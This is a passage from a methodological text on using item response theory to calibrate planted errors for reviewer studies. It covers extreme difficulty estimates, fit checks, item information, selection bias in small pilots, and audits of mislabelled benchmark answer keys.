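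The program fits the logarithm of *a*, so every discrimination must be positive. This is reasonable for well-made errors, but it would hide an error that strong raters miss more often than weak ones. To look for such errors, a researcher can run a second fit with *a* itself as the parameter and a prior that allows negative values, such as normal(1, 1). The prior's positive mean keeps the whole scale from reversing.

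### Errors that everyone or nobody catches

If all 30 raters who attempt an error miss it, the likelihood has no maximum at any finite difficulty. A difficulty of 3 makes this result more probable than a difficulty of 2, a difficulty of 4 makes it more probable still, and so on. If every rater catches the error, the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty falls. Some programs drop such an error, some stop at a large positive or negative value, and some print a warning.

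In a Bayesian fit, the prior makes very large difficulties improbable, so the estimate is finite. But the prior then largely determines its value. If all 30 raters have an ability of 0 and the prior is a normal distribution centred on 0, the most probable difficulties are:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difficulty | Implied catch rate of an average rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 8% |
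| 2 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.2% |

Stan's tutorial on the 2PL uses the widest of these priors. The data support only a lower limit on the difficulty. If the true catch rate were above 9.5%, the chance that at least one of the 30 raters caught the error would be more than 95%. None did, so the difficulty is probably at least 2.3 logits above the raters' ability. It's more honest to report this limit than an estimate such as 3.5.

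Some programs keep the estimates finite with fixed bounds. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) describes a version of joint estimation that does this, partly to handle people who answer every question correctly. When an estimate lands on the bound, the programmer's choice of bound determines its value.

### Runaway estimates in an AI literacy test

Fitted difficulties can also be implausibly extreme when an item has plenty of successes and failures. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, gave 107 multiple-choice questions about AI to 514 people in Germany to develop a test called AICOS. They fitted the three-parameter model, which includes a guessing limit *c*, by maximum likelihood. The difficulties ranged from −11.26 to 53.57, although nearly everyone in such a sample has an ability between −3 and 3. The discriminations ranged from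 −13.15 to 4.41 and the guessing limits from 0 to 0.91.

The logistic regression in step 4 estimates the slope *a* and the log-odds of success at an ability of zero, which is −*ab*. The program then calculates *b* from the ratio of the two, so when the slope is close to zero, a tiny change in it changes *b* enormously. A difficulty of 53.57 therefore doesn't mean that the question is extraordinarily hard.

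Suppose 38% of people answer a question correctly and success has almost nothing to do with ability. With 514 people, the standard error of the discrimination is about 0.09 even if their abilities are known exactly. The estimated difficulty is 10 if the estimated discrimination is 0.05, 49 if it is 0.01 and −10 if it is −0.05. All three fits describe nearly the same flat line at 38%. A researcher who sorts planted errors by difficulty should therefore check their discriminations first, and describe an error whose discrimination is near zero by its catch rate.

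The guessing limit can also trade off against difficulty. In the first fit, one AICOS question had a guessing limit of 0.75, far above what guessing among a few options would give. Markus and colleagues kept it because of its content and refitted the model with 51 questions. The question then had a guessing limit of 0 and a difficulty of −2.84. Because most people answer it correctly, the model fits the data almost equally well whether it treats the question as very easy or very guessable.

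The 51 remaining questions have difficulties between −2.84 and 3.34 and discriminations between 0.34 and 2.20. Markus and colleagues flagged 13 of the original questions for their difficulty, 26 for their discrimination and 29 for their guessing limit, presumably some more than once. They aimed for the recommended 500 people, so a sample of that size doesn't prevent extreme estimates when some questions are weak and each has three parameters to fit.

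### Does the procedure recover known values?

A simulation used to plan a pilot can also check the fitting procedure, because the true values are known. In *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics*, McGrane simulated 400 people answering ten questions. The root-mean-square error was 0.11 logits for the difficulties and 0.83 for the abilities, because each difficulty was estimated from 400 answers and each ability from only ten.

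Recovery shows that the method works if the model is true, but not that the real data follow the model. The most common check for that is item fit statistics. For each attempt, the researcher subtracts the predicted chance *p* from the result *x* (1 or 0). Outfit is the average of (*x* − *p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) over the raters who attempted the error. Infit is the sum of (*x* − *p*)² divided by the sum of *p*(1 − *p*). Both should be close to 1 if the model holds.

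If a rater with a 5% chance of catching an error catches it, the attempt adds 19 to the sum that is averaged to get outfit. With 30 raters, that one catch raises outfit by 0.6. Infit gives such attempts less weight, so a high outfit with a normal infit often points to one or two odd results. Reading those reviews may show whether the scorer matched the comment to the error correctly.

In a Rasch fit, an error with a steeper curve than the others has infit and outfit values below 1, and one with a flatter curve has values above 1. McGrane simulated ten questions, eight with a slope of 1, one with 2.5 and one with 0.4. The flat question had an infit of 1.26 and an outfit of 1.24, the highest of the ten. The steep question had 0.91 and 0.85, but one of the eight ordinary questions had 0.90 and 0.77, so the steep one didn't stand out. All ten questions fall within the range of 0.7 to 1.3 that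 many analysts use.

Some programs convert infit into a *z*-score and flag items beyond 1.96, a rule that should flag 5% of sound items. McGrane found that, for eight questions that all followed the model, it flagged 11.5% with 250 people and 68.4% with 4,000. The rates are too high because the programs calculate the statistic from estimated difficulties and abilities rather than the true ones. A bootstrap corrects this by simulating many data sets from the fitted model, refitting the model to each, and comparing the real statistic with the simulated ones. With the bootstrap, the rate of false flags stayed between 3.3% and 5.0%.

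A small pilot will still miss many flat errors. With 500 people and a bootstrapped test, McGrane detected a slope of 2.5 in 91% of simulations but a slope of 0.5 in only 45%. With 2,000 people, both rates were 100%, but the question with a slope of 2.5 also caused at least one sound question to be flagged in 19% of simulations.

After a Bayesian fit, the researcher can run a similar test called a posterior predictive check, which involves drawing parameters from the posterior, simulating a new table from each draw, and checking whether some feature of the real table would be unusual among the simulated ones. An error's total number of catches is a weak choice of feature, because the error's difficulty was already fitted to match that total. A better choice is the gap between the error's catch rate among the strongest third of raters and its catch rate among the weakest third. If the real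 gap is smaller than the gap in nearly all the simulated tables, the error separates strong raters from weak ones less than the model predicts.

### Second skills and linked errors

To test for a second skill, a researcher can divide the errors into two sets, such as security holes and statistical mistakes, and estimate each rater's ability from each set. If one skill is enough, only about 5% of raters should have two estimates that differ by more than measurement error would explain.

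How the sets are chosen affects the result. When McGrane used the data to choose the split, the test found a second skill in 15% of simulations with 400 people and 30 questions, although there was only one. Splitting the questions into ten easy and ten hard produced false findings in 18% of simulations with 300 people. A bootstrap lowered these rates to 5% and 3%. Errors of one type are often harder than errors of another, so the problem with easy and hard sets is likely to arise with planted errors.

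Passing such a test doesn't prove that there is only one skill. Markus and colleagues found that two models fitted the 51 AICOS questions well, one with a single skill and one with six, including AI ethics and applying AI.

The usual measure of dependence between errors is Q3, the correlation across raters between two errors' leftover differences (*x* − *p*). It should be close to zero or slightly below. Two errors that only careful readers of the appendix can find would have a clearly positive Q3. Markus and colleagues treated values above 0.2 as a warning, found one pair of questions at 0.21, and removed one of the two.

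The 0.2 cutoff can miss linked pairs in short tests and flag many unlinked pairs in small pilots. McGrane made one question's answers depend on another's in a ten-question test with 500 people. The pair had a Q3 of only 0.17, though the next highest was 0.04. Q3 is below zero on average in short tests, and adjusting for this raised the pair's value to 0.27. In a pilot with 30 raters, chance alone would put roughly one pair in ten above 0.2, which is more than forty of the 435 pairs among thirty errors. With so few raters, it makes more sense to examine only pairs of errors in the same document. If two errors are linked, the researcher can keep one, or score the pair as a single item with 0, 1 or 2 catches.

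A fit can pass all these checks and still contain useless items. For the 107 AICOS questions, infit and outfit stayed within 0.7 to 1.3 and the overall fit measures were very good, even though one question had a difficulty of 53.57. A question that barely separates skilled from unskilled test takers can still fit well if the model allows a flat curve. Fit statistics measure the distance between the data and the fitted curve, so the analyst also has to check whether the curve makes sense for a planted error.

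### What a flat or falling curve means

A discrimination near zero means strong raters catch the error no more often than weak ones. Catching it may depend on knowledge unrelated to reviewing skill, or the scorer may be crediting vague comments that any rater could write. A negative discrimination means weak raters catch the error more often. The most worrying explanation is that the planted error is not an error, and strong raters are right not to flag it.

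Suppose that the data file for error B ends with a row of totals. A loop that skips the last row is then correct, and the planted error isn't an error. The loop is reported by 40% of crowd raters but 15% of experts, who open the file and see the totals. The two groups are 1.6 logits apart in ability, so these rates give a discrimination of −0.8. In a 2PL that allows negative discrimination, reporting the loop lowers a rater's ability estimate. In a Rasch fit, reporting it raises the estimate, so experts who correctly don't report the loop get lower estimates than if they had.

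In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this pattern to search for wrong answer keys in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. A wrong reference answer is like a planted error that isn't actually an error. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, including multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and tests in which a model picks the best of several responses.

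They fitted the four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit *d* to the guessing limit *c*:

P(match with the reference) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Land and Bikel fitted the item response model in two stages so that bad questions wouldn't distort the abilities. The first stage estimated abilities from the 16,300 questions on which models were more likely to succeed if they were more accurate on the rest of the same subset. It also kept every difficulty between −2 and 2, because flat curves can otherwise produce extreme values. The second stage held the abilities fixed and refitted each question twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. With *d* at 1, stronger models match the reference more often, while with *d* at 0, the curve falls from *c* towards zero, so stronger models match it less often. They flagged a question if the falling curve fitted the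 answers better.

The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions in the second stage. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments on both sides and label each question as correctly keyed, mislabelled or subjective. By these labels, 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The table compares several ways of ranking the questions, excluding the subjective ones.

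| Ranking by | Mislabelled in the top 100 | Mislabelled in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement of the ten strongest models with the reference | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low upper limit *d* | 95% | 87% |
| Low discrimination in a plain 2PL | 95% | 72.5% |
| Disagreement of all models with the reference | 80% | 73.5% |

Picking out items with low 2PL discrimination finds the worst cases almost as well as the full method, but its precision drops soon afterwards. Counting how many of the strongest models reject the reference loses less precision. A researcher with a small pilot can do the same by listing the errors that the best raters miss.

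Some of the mislabelled questions had plainly wrong reference answers. In one, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the reference answer for how many they eat in thirty days is 150. The right answer, 240, wasn't among the options.

### What the audit missed

If the 3% applies to all 18,290 unflagged questions, about 550 of them were mislabelled or subjective, compared with about 710 of the flagged ones. The method therefore found a little over half of the mislabelled or subjective questions.

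Land and Bikel treated all the reference answers in GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, as correct because experts wrote and checked them. The method still flagged 6 of its 165 questions, or 4%, close to the rate for all questions. In these false alarms, weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel conclude that response data can't distinguish these questions from mislabelled ones, and that the flags identify questions to review.

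The share of mislabelled questions in the top 100 also fell with fewer models, from 97% with 57 models to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. With 7 models, plain disagreement did slightly better. A planted-error study with a handful of AI raters is closest to the 7-model case.

The precision figures also depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which may share biases with the models it judged. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out shared biases. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-ranked questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real failures but sometimes sided with the reference answer when the label "subjective" would have been fairer.

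Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (one trained to score answers), agreed with 78% of the flagged references on the preference tests, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the answers in training or been tuned too closely to these benchmarks. An AI reviewer tested on a published set of planted errors is suspect for the same reasons if it keeps reporting errors that better reviewers rightly reject.

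### Subtle, harmless or not an error

Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions before fitting because all the generative models gave the same answer. On 27 of these, every model rejected the reference. Land and Bikel inspected those 27 by hand and classed 22 as mislabelled and 5 as subjective, so none was a sound question that was just too hard.

In free review, a reviewer who sees nothing wrong writes nothing, so a very subtle error and a non-existent one both produce a column of zeros. The fact that nobody catches a planted error therefore doesn't show that it is probably invalid. The inference is stronger when models choose between two answers, because a model that can't tell them apart still picks the reference half of the time. If every model rejects the reference, something must have attracted them to the other answer.

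Discrimination is also hard to estimate from only a few catches. If 15 crowd raters and 15 experts attempt an error and the only three catches come from crowd raters, the estimated discrimination will be negative. But when both groups are equally likely to catch the error, three catches will all come from crowd raters 11% of the time.

RM-Bench, one of the audited benchmarks, contains planted errors. Its builders asked a model to insert factual errors into good answers to chat questions, and people verified the results. Each test pairs a good answer with a flawed one. The audit flagged 13% of the pairs in which both answers were detailed plain text, and 32% of those in which the good answer was shortened and the flawed one was detailed and formatted.

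Reading the flagged pairs showed several problems. In some, the error insertion had failed, so both answers had the same content. In others, the shortened answer was useless. For example, one supposedly good answer to a request for a program only restated the request in a sentence, so the flawed answer was better. Some errors were real but hardly mattered. In a pair about an Indonesian chicken dish, the planted error was calling it a soup instead of a curry, and the flawed answer had the more authentic recipe.

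The researcher can't tell from the table of catches which explanation is right, so other evidence is needed. The easiest way to get it is to show the altered passage next to the original to experts who didn't take part in the pilot, and ask them whether the change made the passage wrong and whether the error matters.

| Evidence | Subtle error | Harmless error | Not an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who see the change | Agree it is wrong and matters | Agree it is wrong but would let it pass | Call it correct, or disagree |
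| A demonstration, such as an input that gives a wrong total | Exists | Exists, but the consequence is trivial | Nobody can produce one |
| Raters asked afterwards about the passage | Mostly didn't notice anything | Often noticed and didn't report it | Often noticed and thought it was right |

The demonstration is the strongest of the three for code because it doesn't rest on anyone's opinion, but it can miss errors. In another part of RM-Bench, programs counted as correct if they passed a set of tests. One program passed even though it returned only the second of the two numbers it was meant to return, because of how JavaScript treats a pair in parentheses. The experts should also see some errors that fitted well, mixed in at random, so that they don't expect every case to be doubtful. Land and Bikel's hand review concentrated on suspicious questions, so it doesn't provide a comparison with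 questions that fitted well.

The share of uncaught errors that are invalid depends on how many planted errors are invalid and how many valid ones every rater misses. Human auditors judged about 86% of the items in *Tampered ML* valid. Suppose that 14 of 100 planted errors are invalid and nobody catches them, and that all 30 raters miss the same 5% of the 86 valid ones, or about 4. Then 14 of the 18 uncaught errors are invalid. If the researcher made the valid errors subtler and all 30 raters miss the same 20% of them, or about 17, then 14 of the 31 uncaught errors are invalid.

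A subtle error should stay in the record with a lower limit for its difficulty. A harmless one may be worth keeping if the study measures how many flaws raters report, but its difficulty depends on their standards as much as their skill. A planted error that turns out to be correct is in effect a clean document, and the raters who reported it raised false alarms. The researcher should move it to the controls and refit the model, because every rater's ability was estimated partly from the wrong answer key.

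## Which errors should be kept so that catch rates stay off zero and one?

After removing the invalid errors, the researcher must choose which of the valid ones to use in the main study. The researcher can use the fitted difficulties and discriminations to predict which errors will have catch rates away from zero and one in every group.

### The range of usable difficulties

Suppose the typical catch rate should stay between 10% and 90% in every group. These limits are log-odds of about −2.2 and 2.2, because a catch rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and ln 9 is about 2.2. In the 2PL, the log-odds of a catch are *a*(θ − *b*), so a group's ability can lie at most about 2.2/*a* above or below the error's difficulty.

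Let θ_lo be the typical ability in the weakest group and θ_hi the typical ability in the strongest. The strongest group stays at or below 90% if *b* is at least θ_hi − 2.2/*a*. The weakest stays at or above 10% if *b* is at most θ_lo + 2.2/*a*. Together:

θ_hi − 2.2/*a* ≤ *b* ≤ θ_lo + 2.2/*a*

Some difficulty satisfies both conditions only if θ_hi − θ_lo is at most 4.4/*a*. In the running example, the groups' abilities are −0.8 and 0.8:

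| Error | *a* | Allowed difficulties | Actual *b* | Crowd catch rate | Expert catch rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.40 to 1.40 | −1.5 | 67% | 90.9% | Too easy for experts |
| B | 1.8 | −0.42 to 0.42 | 0.2 | 14% | 75% | Passes |
| C | 0.8 | −1.95 to 1.95 | 2.0 | 9.6% | 28% | Too hard for the crowd |

Only error B passes, but A and C each miss by a tenth of a logit or less. A pilot with 30 raters per error has a margin of error of at least 0.7 logits, so it couldn't establish that either one fails. The limits of 10% and 90% are also a convention. All three errors pass with limits of 5% and 95%, but none passes with 20% and 80%, and an error as steep as B would fail those limits at any difficulty. It makes sense to keep errors that narrowly miss the limits in reserve.

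The lower limit also has to be well above the raters' false-alarm rate. The experts in *EduPanel* flagged 10% of the correct scores, so an error they caught 10% of the time would be flagged no more often than a correct score.

The higher an error's discrimination, the closer together the groups' abilities must be. Crowd raters and experts are 1.6 logits apart, which allows discriminations up to 2.75. If the study adds an AI model with an ability of 2.0, the range grows to 2.8 logits and the maximum discrimination falls to about 1.6. Error B no longer qualifies, because the model catches it 96% of the time.

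AI models may well differ this much. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, fitted a version of the 2PL to AI systems' graded answers on 820 problems, and the ranked systems span roughly 3 logits. That range is only a rough guide because it comes from graded scores, not catches. If AI reviewers had the same range, no error with a discrimination above about 1.5 would keep catch rates well away from zero and one for all of them. Gemma 4 31B was about a logit weaker with its reasoning step switched off, so a researcher should treat the same model under two settings as two raters.

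### How much an error tells about a rater

The rule gives a yes or no, but errors within the limits still differ in usefulness. Item information measures how much one attempt tells about a rater's ability. In the 2PL it is

*a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the rater's chance of a catch. Like the information about an error's difficulty, it is highest at *p* = 0.5, as *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) notes. At a catch rate of 10% or 90%, an error gives 36% of its maximum information. Wright and Douglas, in *Best Test Design and Self-Tailored Testing*, point out that *p*(1 − *p*) changes only mildly between 20% and 80%, and at those two points it is still 64% of the maximum.

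If catches are independent once a rater's ability is known, the information from several errors adds up. The sum, as a function of ability, is the test information curve. The standard error of a rater's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the sum.

| Error | θ = −2 | Crowd (−0.8) | θ = 0 | Expert (0.8) | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
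| C | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Standard error | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

For a typical expert, B gives more than seven times as much information as A, but B's information falls off quickly at higher and lower abilities. For a rater with an ability of 2, the flat and very hard error C gives more information than B, and at −2 the easy error A gives four times as much as B. Steep errors like B are the best choice if the researcher knows the raters' approximate abilities, and a poor choice otherwise.

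Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the test taker's earlier answers, have the same problem. *Item Response Theory* notes that if the early ability estimate is far off, the question that gives the most information at that estimate may give little at the true ability. One remedy is to ask less discriminating questions first and save the more discriminating ones until the estimate has settled. A planted-error study usually fixes its set of errors in advance, so the equivalent precaution is to include some less discriminating errors when the pilot left the groups' abilities uncertain.

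### Building a set to a target

The researcher can choose the precision first and then look for a set that reaches it. A standard error of 0.5 logits requires information of 1/0.5², or 4. To reach it for both groups:

1. Calculate each candidate error's information at −0.8 and at 0.8.
2. Add the candidate that reduces the remaining shortfall most, counting nothing beyond the target at either ability.
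3. Repeat until the set reaches 4 at both abilities.

Suppose the candidates include several errors like B and several mirror images of it, with the same discrimination and a difficulty of −0.2. One of each gives a total information of 0.39 + 0.61 = 1.0 at both abilities, so four of each reach the target. Eight errors like B would give the same average information, but with a standard error of 0.45 for experts and 0.56 for crowd raters.

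Eight errors are few because they are steep. Two other sets reach the same precision for these two groups with errors that all have a discrimination of 1:

| Set | Standard error at θ = 0 | At −0.8 and 0.8 | At θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors, *a* = 1.8, difficulties −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 19 errors, *a* = 1, all with difficulty 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 23 errors, *a* = 1, evenly spaced from −2 to 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

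The steep set takes about a third of the raters' time, but it is much less precise for an AI model with an ability of 2. The evenly spaced set needs the most errors and loses the least precision when a stronger rater joins the study.

The third set follows Wright and Douglas's method, which assumes the Rasch model. They centre the difficulties on the average ability of the people being measured, spread them evenly over four standard deviations of that ability, and add items until the standard error is small enough. If all the items lie within two logits of a person's ability, the standard error is between 2/√*L* and 3/√*L* for a test of *L* items, or between 0.4 and 0.6 for 25 errors. The four-standard-deviation rule was rarely less than 90% as efficient as the best spread. For groups as close in ability as these crowd raters and experts, equal difficulties are slightly more efficient, as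 the 19-error set shows, but the wider spread protects against a wrong guess about the raters' abilities.

The researcher also wants a mix of errors. *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* (2026) describes a blueprint that fixes the length of a test, the number of questions from each content category, the limits of several difficulty bands and a range for the average difficulty. Each combination of category and band has its own quota. For planted errors, the categories could be wrong statements, faulty calculations and omissions. The method then searches for the questions with the highest information averaged over the expected abilities. If the raters are experts and crowd workers, setting a minimum level of information for each group is safer than using an average, because a high value for experts can offset a low one for the crowd.

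Gospodinov, Karaibrahimova and Filipov (2021), in *Exceeding Information Targets in Fixed-Form Test Assembly*, recommend choosing sets of items whose information exceeds the target curve. Test makers have traditionally tried to match the curve so that every version of an exam is equally precise, but a researcher who needs only one set has no reason to do so. Far more sets exceed a target than match it, and those that exceed it have a smaller error than the target allows, provided the difficulties and discriminations are correct.

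The information curve also depends on who took the pilot. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), 45 students answered 22 exam questions, but only 17 could be fitted because the answers to the rest didn't vary. The information curve for those 17 peaked at an ability of about 0.1, close to the students' average. The set therefore suits students like these, and a much stronger class could find most of it too easy.

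### Ability varies within a group

The calculations so far treat every crowd rater as typical. If abilities within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the group's average catch rate moves towards 50%:

| Error | Typical crowd rater | Crowd average | Typical expert | Expert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 64% | 91% | 88% |
| B | 14% | 23% | 75% | 67% |
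| C | 10% | 12% | 28% | 30% |

The effect is largest for the steep error B. Some crowd raters are much more skilled than the typical one, and they raise the average catch rate by more than the weakest raters lower it, because a catch rate can't fall below zero.

All three errors now have average catch rates between 10% and 90% in both groups, so a researcher who looked only at group averages from a pilot would keep them all. But an acceptable average can hide many raters at the floor. The crowd catches B 23% of the time on average, yet about 41% of crowd raters have less than a 10% chance of catching it. This is a serious problem if the study has to rank the crowd raters, since B can't separate the weaker ones from each other, but it matters little if the study only compares group averages.

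### Ranking raters and detecting a change

Ranking requires a precise estimate for each rater. If two raters are half a logit apart and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the estimates come out in the right order about 76% of the time. With four times as many planted errors, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the figure rises to 92%. Adding more raters doesn't help. A ranking study should therefore give each rater many errors, with difficulties spread over the raters' whole range of ability.

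Detecting a change, such as the effect of training or of a new tool, requires a precise average for each condition. In the earlier example, training added 0.5 logits to everyone's ability. The last column gives the attempts per condition needed for an 80% chance of detecting that gain, by the formula used there:

| Error | Group | Catch rate before | After | Attempts needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
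| A | Crowd | 67% | 77% | 310 |
| A | Expert | 91% | 94% | 940 |
| B | Crowd | 14% | 29% | 120 |
| B | Expert | 75% | 88% | 130 |
| C | Crowd | 10% | 14% | 970 |
| C | Expert | 28% | 36% | 450 |

Error B gives more information about experts than about crowd raters, but detecting an improvement with it takes slightly fewer attempts from the crowd, because the improvement moves crowd raters towards a 50% catch rate and experts away from it. The best errors for detecting an improvement therefore have difficulties halfway between the group's abilities before and after the improvement, a little above its present level.

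The table treats all raters in a group as equally able. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each rater's ability is estimated from eight errors with a standard error of 0.5, detecting a gain of 0.5 logits takes about 79 raters in each condition. Giving every rater 32 errors lowers that only to 67, because most of the noise comes from differences between raters. The money is therefore better spent on recruiting more raters than on planting more errors.

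A design that needs fewer raters has each rater work in both conditions, with a different set of eight errors in each. The rater's ability cancels out, and about 16 raters are enough if the training helps everyone equally. The two sets need similar information curves, so matching a target is useful here. A coin toss for each rater should decide which set goes with which condition, so that any remaining difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of the condition. Training can't be undone, so this design works better for testing a tool that raters can use for half of the documents.

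The two purposes can also require different kinds of error. An error with a flat curve adds little to a ranking. But if omissions have flat curves and the training teaches people to look for missing text, a set chosen for information would leave out the errors the training helps people catch.

### Errors that pass by luck

All these calculations treat the pilot's estimates as true. Selection makes the estimates less accurate, because an unsuitable error can pass a filter by chance in the pilot.

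Suppose a researcher tests the errors on ten pilot raters and drops every error that more than eight of them catch. An error with a true catch rate of 95% still has about a 9% chance of being kept. The errors kept this way will have an average catch rate of 79% in the pilot, but 95% in the main study.

How much harm this does depends on how many of the candidates are easy. If 80 of 100 have a true catch rate of 95% and the other 20 have one of 60%, about seven of the easy ones and 19 of the others pass. More than a quarter of the final set is then at the ceiling, even though every error in it passed the pilot. OpenAI required a critic to miss each new bug at least once in three attempts, and this rule lets easy bugs through in the same way.

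Choosing errors by information also favours those whose discrimination was overestimated, because information rises with the square of discrimination. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2025) describes this bias. If an error's true discrimination is 1 and the pilot estimates it at 1.8, its peak information appears to be 0.81 but is actually 0.25. If the discriminations of all eight errors in the steep set above were overestimated by this much, the standard error for crowd raters and experts would be 0.77 instead of the expected 0.50.

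Estimates this wrong are common in small pilots. *Estimability before accuracy* simulated tests of 40 people in which no question had a true discrimination above about 2. Among the fits that produced usable answers, the largest fitted discrimination averaged 5.77. With 200 people it was still 2.64. The planted error with the highest estimated discrimination in a small pilot is therefore probably the one whose discrimination is most overestimated.

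The danger is greater when the researcher picks a few items from a long list. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* found a correlation of 0.82 between the estimated discriminations and their standard errors in a quality-of-life questionnaire, so the items that looked best also tended to have the least certain estimates. But penalising the items with the highest estimates would hardly have changed the ranking. A high discrimination usually comes with a larger standard error, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

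### Shrinkage and a second sample

Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average of the whole batch, more strongly when there is less data on that error. In the example with 80 easy errors, the average catch rate is 88%, and given the spread of the true rates, this average counts as much as about four extra attempts per error. An error that eight of ten raters caught then has an estimated catch rate of 82%, and one that seven caught has 75%, so only the second is under the 80% cap.

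A second sample tests the survivors again with new raters. The table compares these remedies with a larger pilot, all for the same 100 candidates:

| Rule for keeping an error | Easy errors kept (of 80) | Others kept (of 20) | Share of the set that is too easy | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 8 of 10 raters catch it | 6.9 | 19.1 | 27% | 1,000 |
| At most 7 of 10, as shrinkage implies | 0.9 | 16.7 | 5% | 1,000 |
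| At most 8 of 10, then again with 10 new raters | 0.6 | 18.2 | 3% | 1,260 |
| At most 24 of 30 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 1% | 3,000 |

Shrinkage needs no extra attempts but discards a few more good errors. The second sample keeps more of them and takes about a quarter more attempts, because only the 26 errors kept after the first sample need testing again. It also provides fresh estimates of difficulty, which are unbiased if the researcher uses the second sample only to estimate. Using it to drop more errors, as in the table, brings back the same bias to a smaller degree.

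The hierarchical Bayesian model from the discussion of pilot sizes shrinks the discrimination estimates. Fink and colleagues simulated adaptive tests that chose 20 to 40 questions from a pool of 300. When only 100 people answered each question in the calibration, ignoring the errors in the questions' estimated parameters biased the ability estimates by up to 40% of the standard deviation of ability. A correction to the ability estimates removed up to 33% of the bias. Combining it with a selection rule that averages each question's information over plausible parameter values removed up to 69%, and a fully Bayesian procedure removed up to 84%.

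The Bayesian procedure also used the hierarchical model for calibration, while the others used maximum likelihood, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from shrinking the discriminations at the start. All the data followed the 2PL, and even the smallest calibration sample was ten times the size of a ten-rater pilot. The case for shrinkage should be even stronger in a pilot that small.

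Another option is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty when choosing items. *Real-Time Dynamic Adaptive Test Assembly for Personalized Measurement of Cognitive Abilities* does this for a bank that mixes tested questions with new ones whose parameters are only predicted. The original version treated the tested questions' parameters as exact, so it favoured those questions too much. Correcting this raised the average number of new questions in a test from 3.2 to 4.6. The gap in test information grew from 0.158 to 0.213, still far below the 1.495 of a method that ignored uncertainty. A researcher with both well-piloted and untried errors should likewise allow for uncertainty in both.

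### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak selected the errors for his benchmark without a fitted model. He drew up a list of 62 error types, from statistical mistakes to unsupported claims about cause, to make the errors varied, and planted ten errors in each of ten papers. Catch rates in the first version were at the ceiling, so he replaced its errors with harder ones.

His results for the final set average out to a catch rate of 54% across the eleven systems, which is close to the ideal, but the rates for individual errors can still be far from one half. If all 100 errors had been equally hard for any given system, and the systems had missed them independently, the chance that all eleven would miss a particular error would be about 1 in 6,500. Yet all eleven missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. So the errors must vary widely in difficulty, or the systems must share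 blind spots, and probably both.

Eleven systems are too few to show that the seven uncaught errors fall below the 10% limit. An error with a true catch rate of 10% would escape all eleven about 31% of the time, and an error that nobody caught could have a rate as high as 24%. The systems also aren't independent, since several are the same model with different settings. Running the models three more times found no further errors, so repeated runs wouldn't settle the question.

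Dropping the seven errors wouldn't change the ranking of the systems. The best system's score would rise from 71% to 76% and the worst system's from 30% to 32%. Litvak warns that the order of systems with close scores means little.

But dropping them would hide what all the systems overlook. Together, the systems' comments catch 93 of the 100 errors. Without the seven that every system misses, they would catch 93 of 93, and a reader could conclude that a combination of AI reviewers finds everything. A later system that learned to ask for missing disclosures would also get no credit for it.

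The loss would be greater in a study with several groups. Litvak tested no people, but if experienced psychologists caught most of the seven errors, these would be the ones on which people and AI systems differ most. A rule that keeps only errors suitable for every group would remove them. The rule makes a set better at measuring raters along one scale, but it also makes the groups look more alike than they are.

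Some evidence suggests that the blind spot is real. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited text. But he only spot-checked the planted errors, so some of the seven may not be errors that a reviewer should report. Showing the deleted sentences to a few psychologists would help settle this.

If the seven errors are valid, the researcher can leave them out of the ability estimates and report them separately, as 0 of 7 for every system. They should also stay in the documents for later raters. Litvak considered using catch rates to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type, the papers may contain ten times as many as the reviewers report. He notes that the calculation breaks down for a type that no system catches.

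## Do the fitted difficulties hold for other raters and for natural errors?

A pilot costs less with crowd raters than with experts, and less still with AI models. Using the values fitted in a cheaper pilot for a more expensive group assumes that each error has the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups. If it does, the differences between error difficulties should be the same across pilots in the Rasch model and proportional in the 2PL.

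### Putting two pilots on one scale

Even if the model holds for both crowd raters and experts, a pilot with each group will report different numbers for the same errors when each team sets the average ability of its own raters to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Every error then satisfies

*b*(crowd) = *A* × *b*(expert) + *B*

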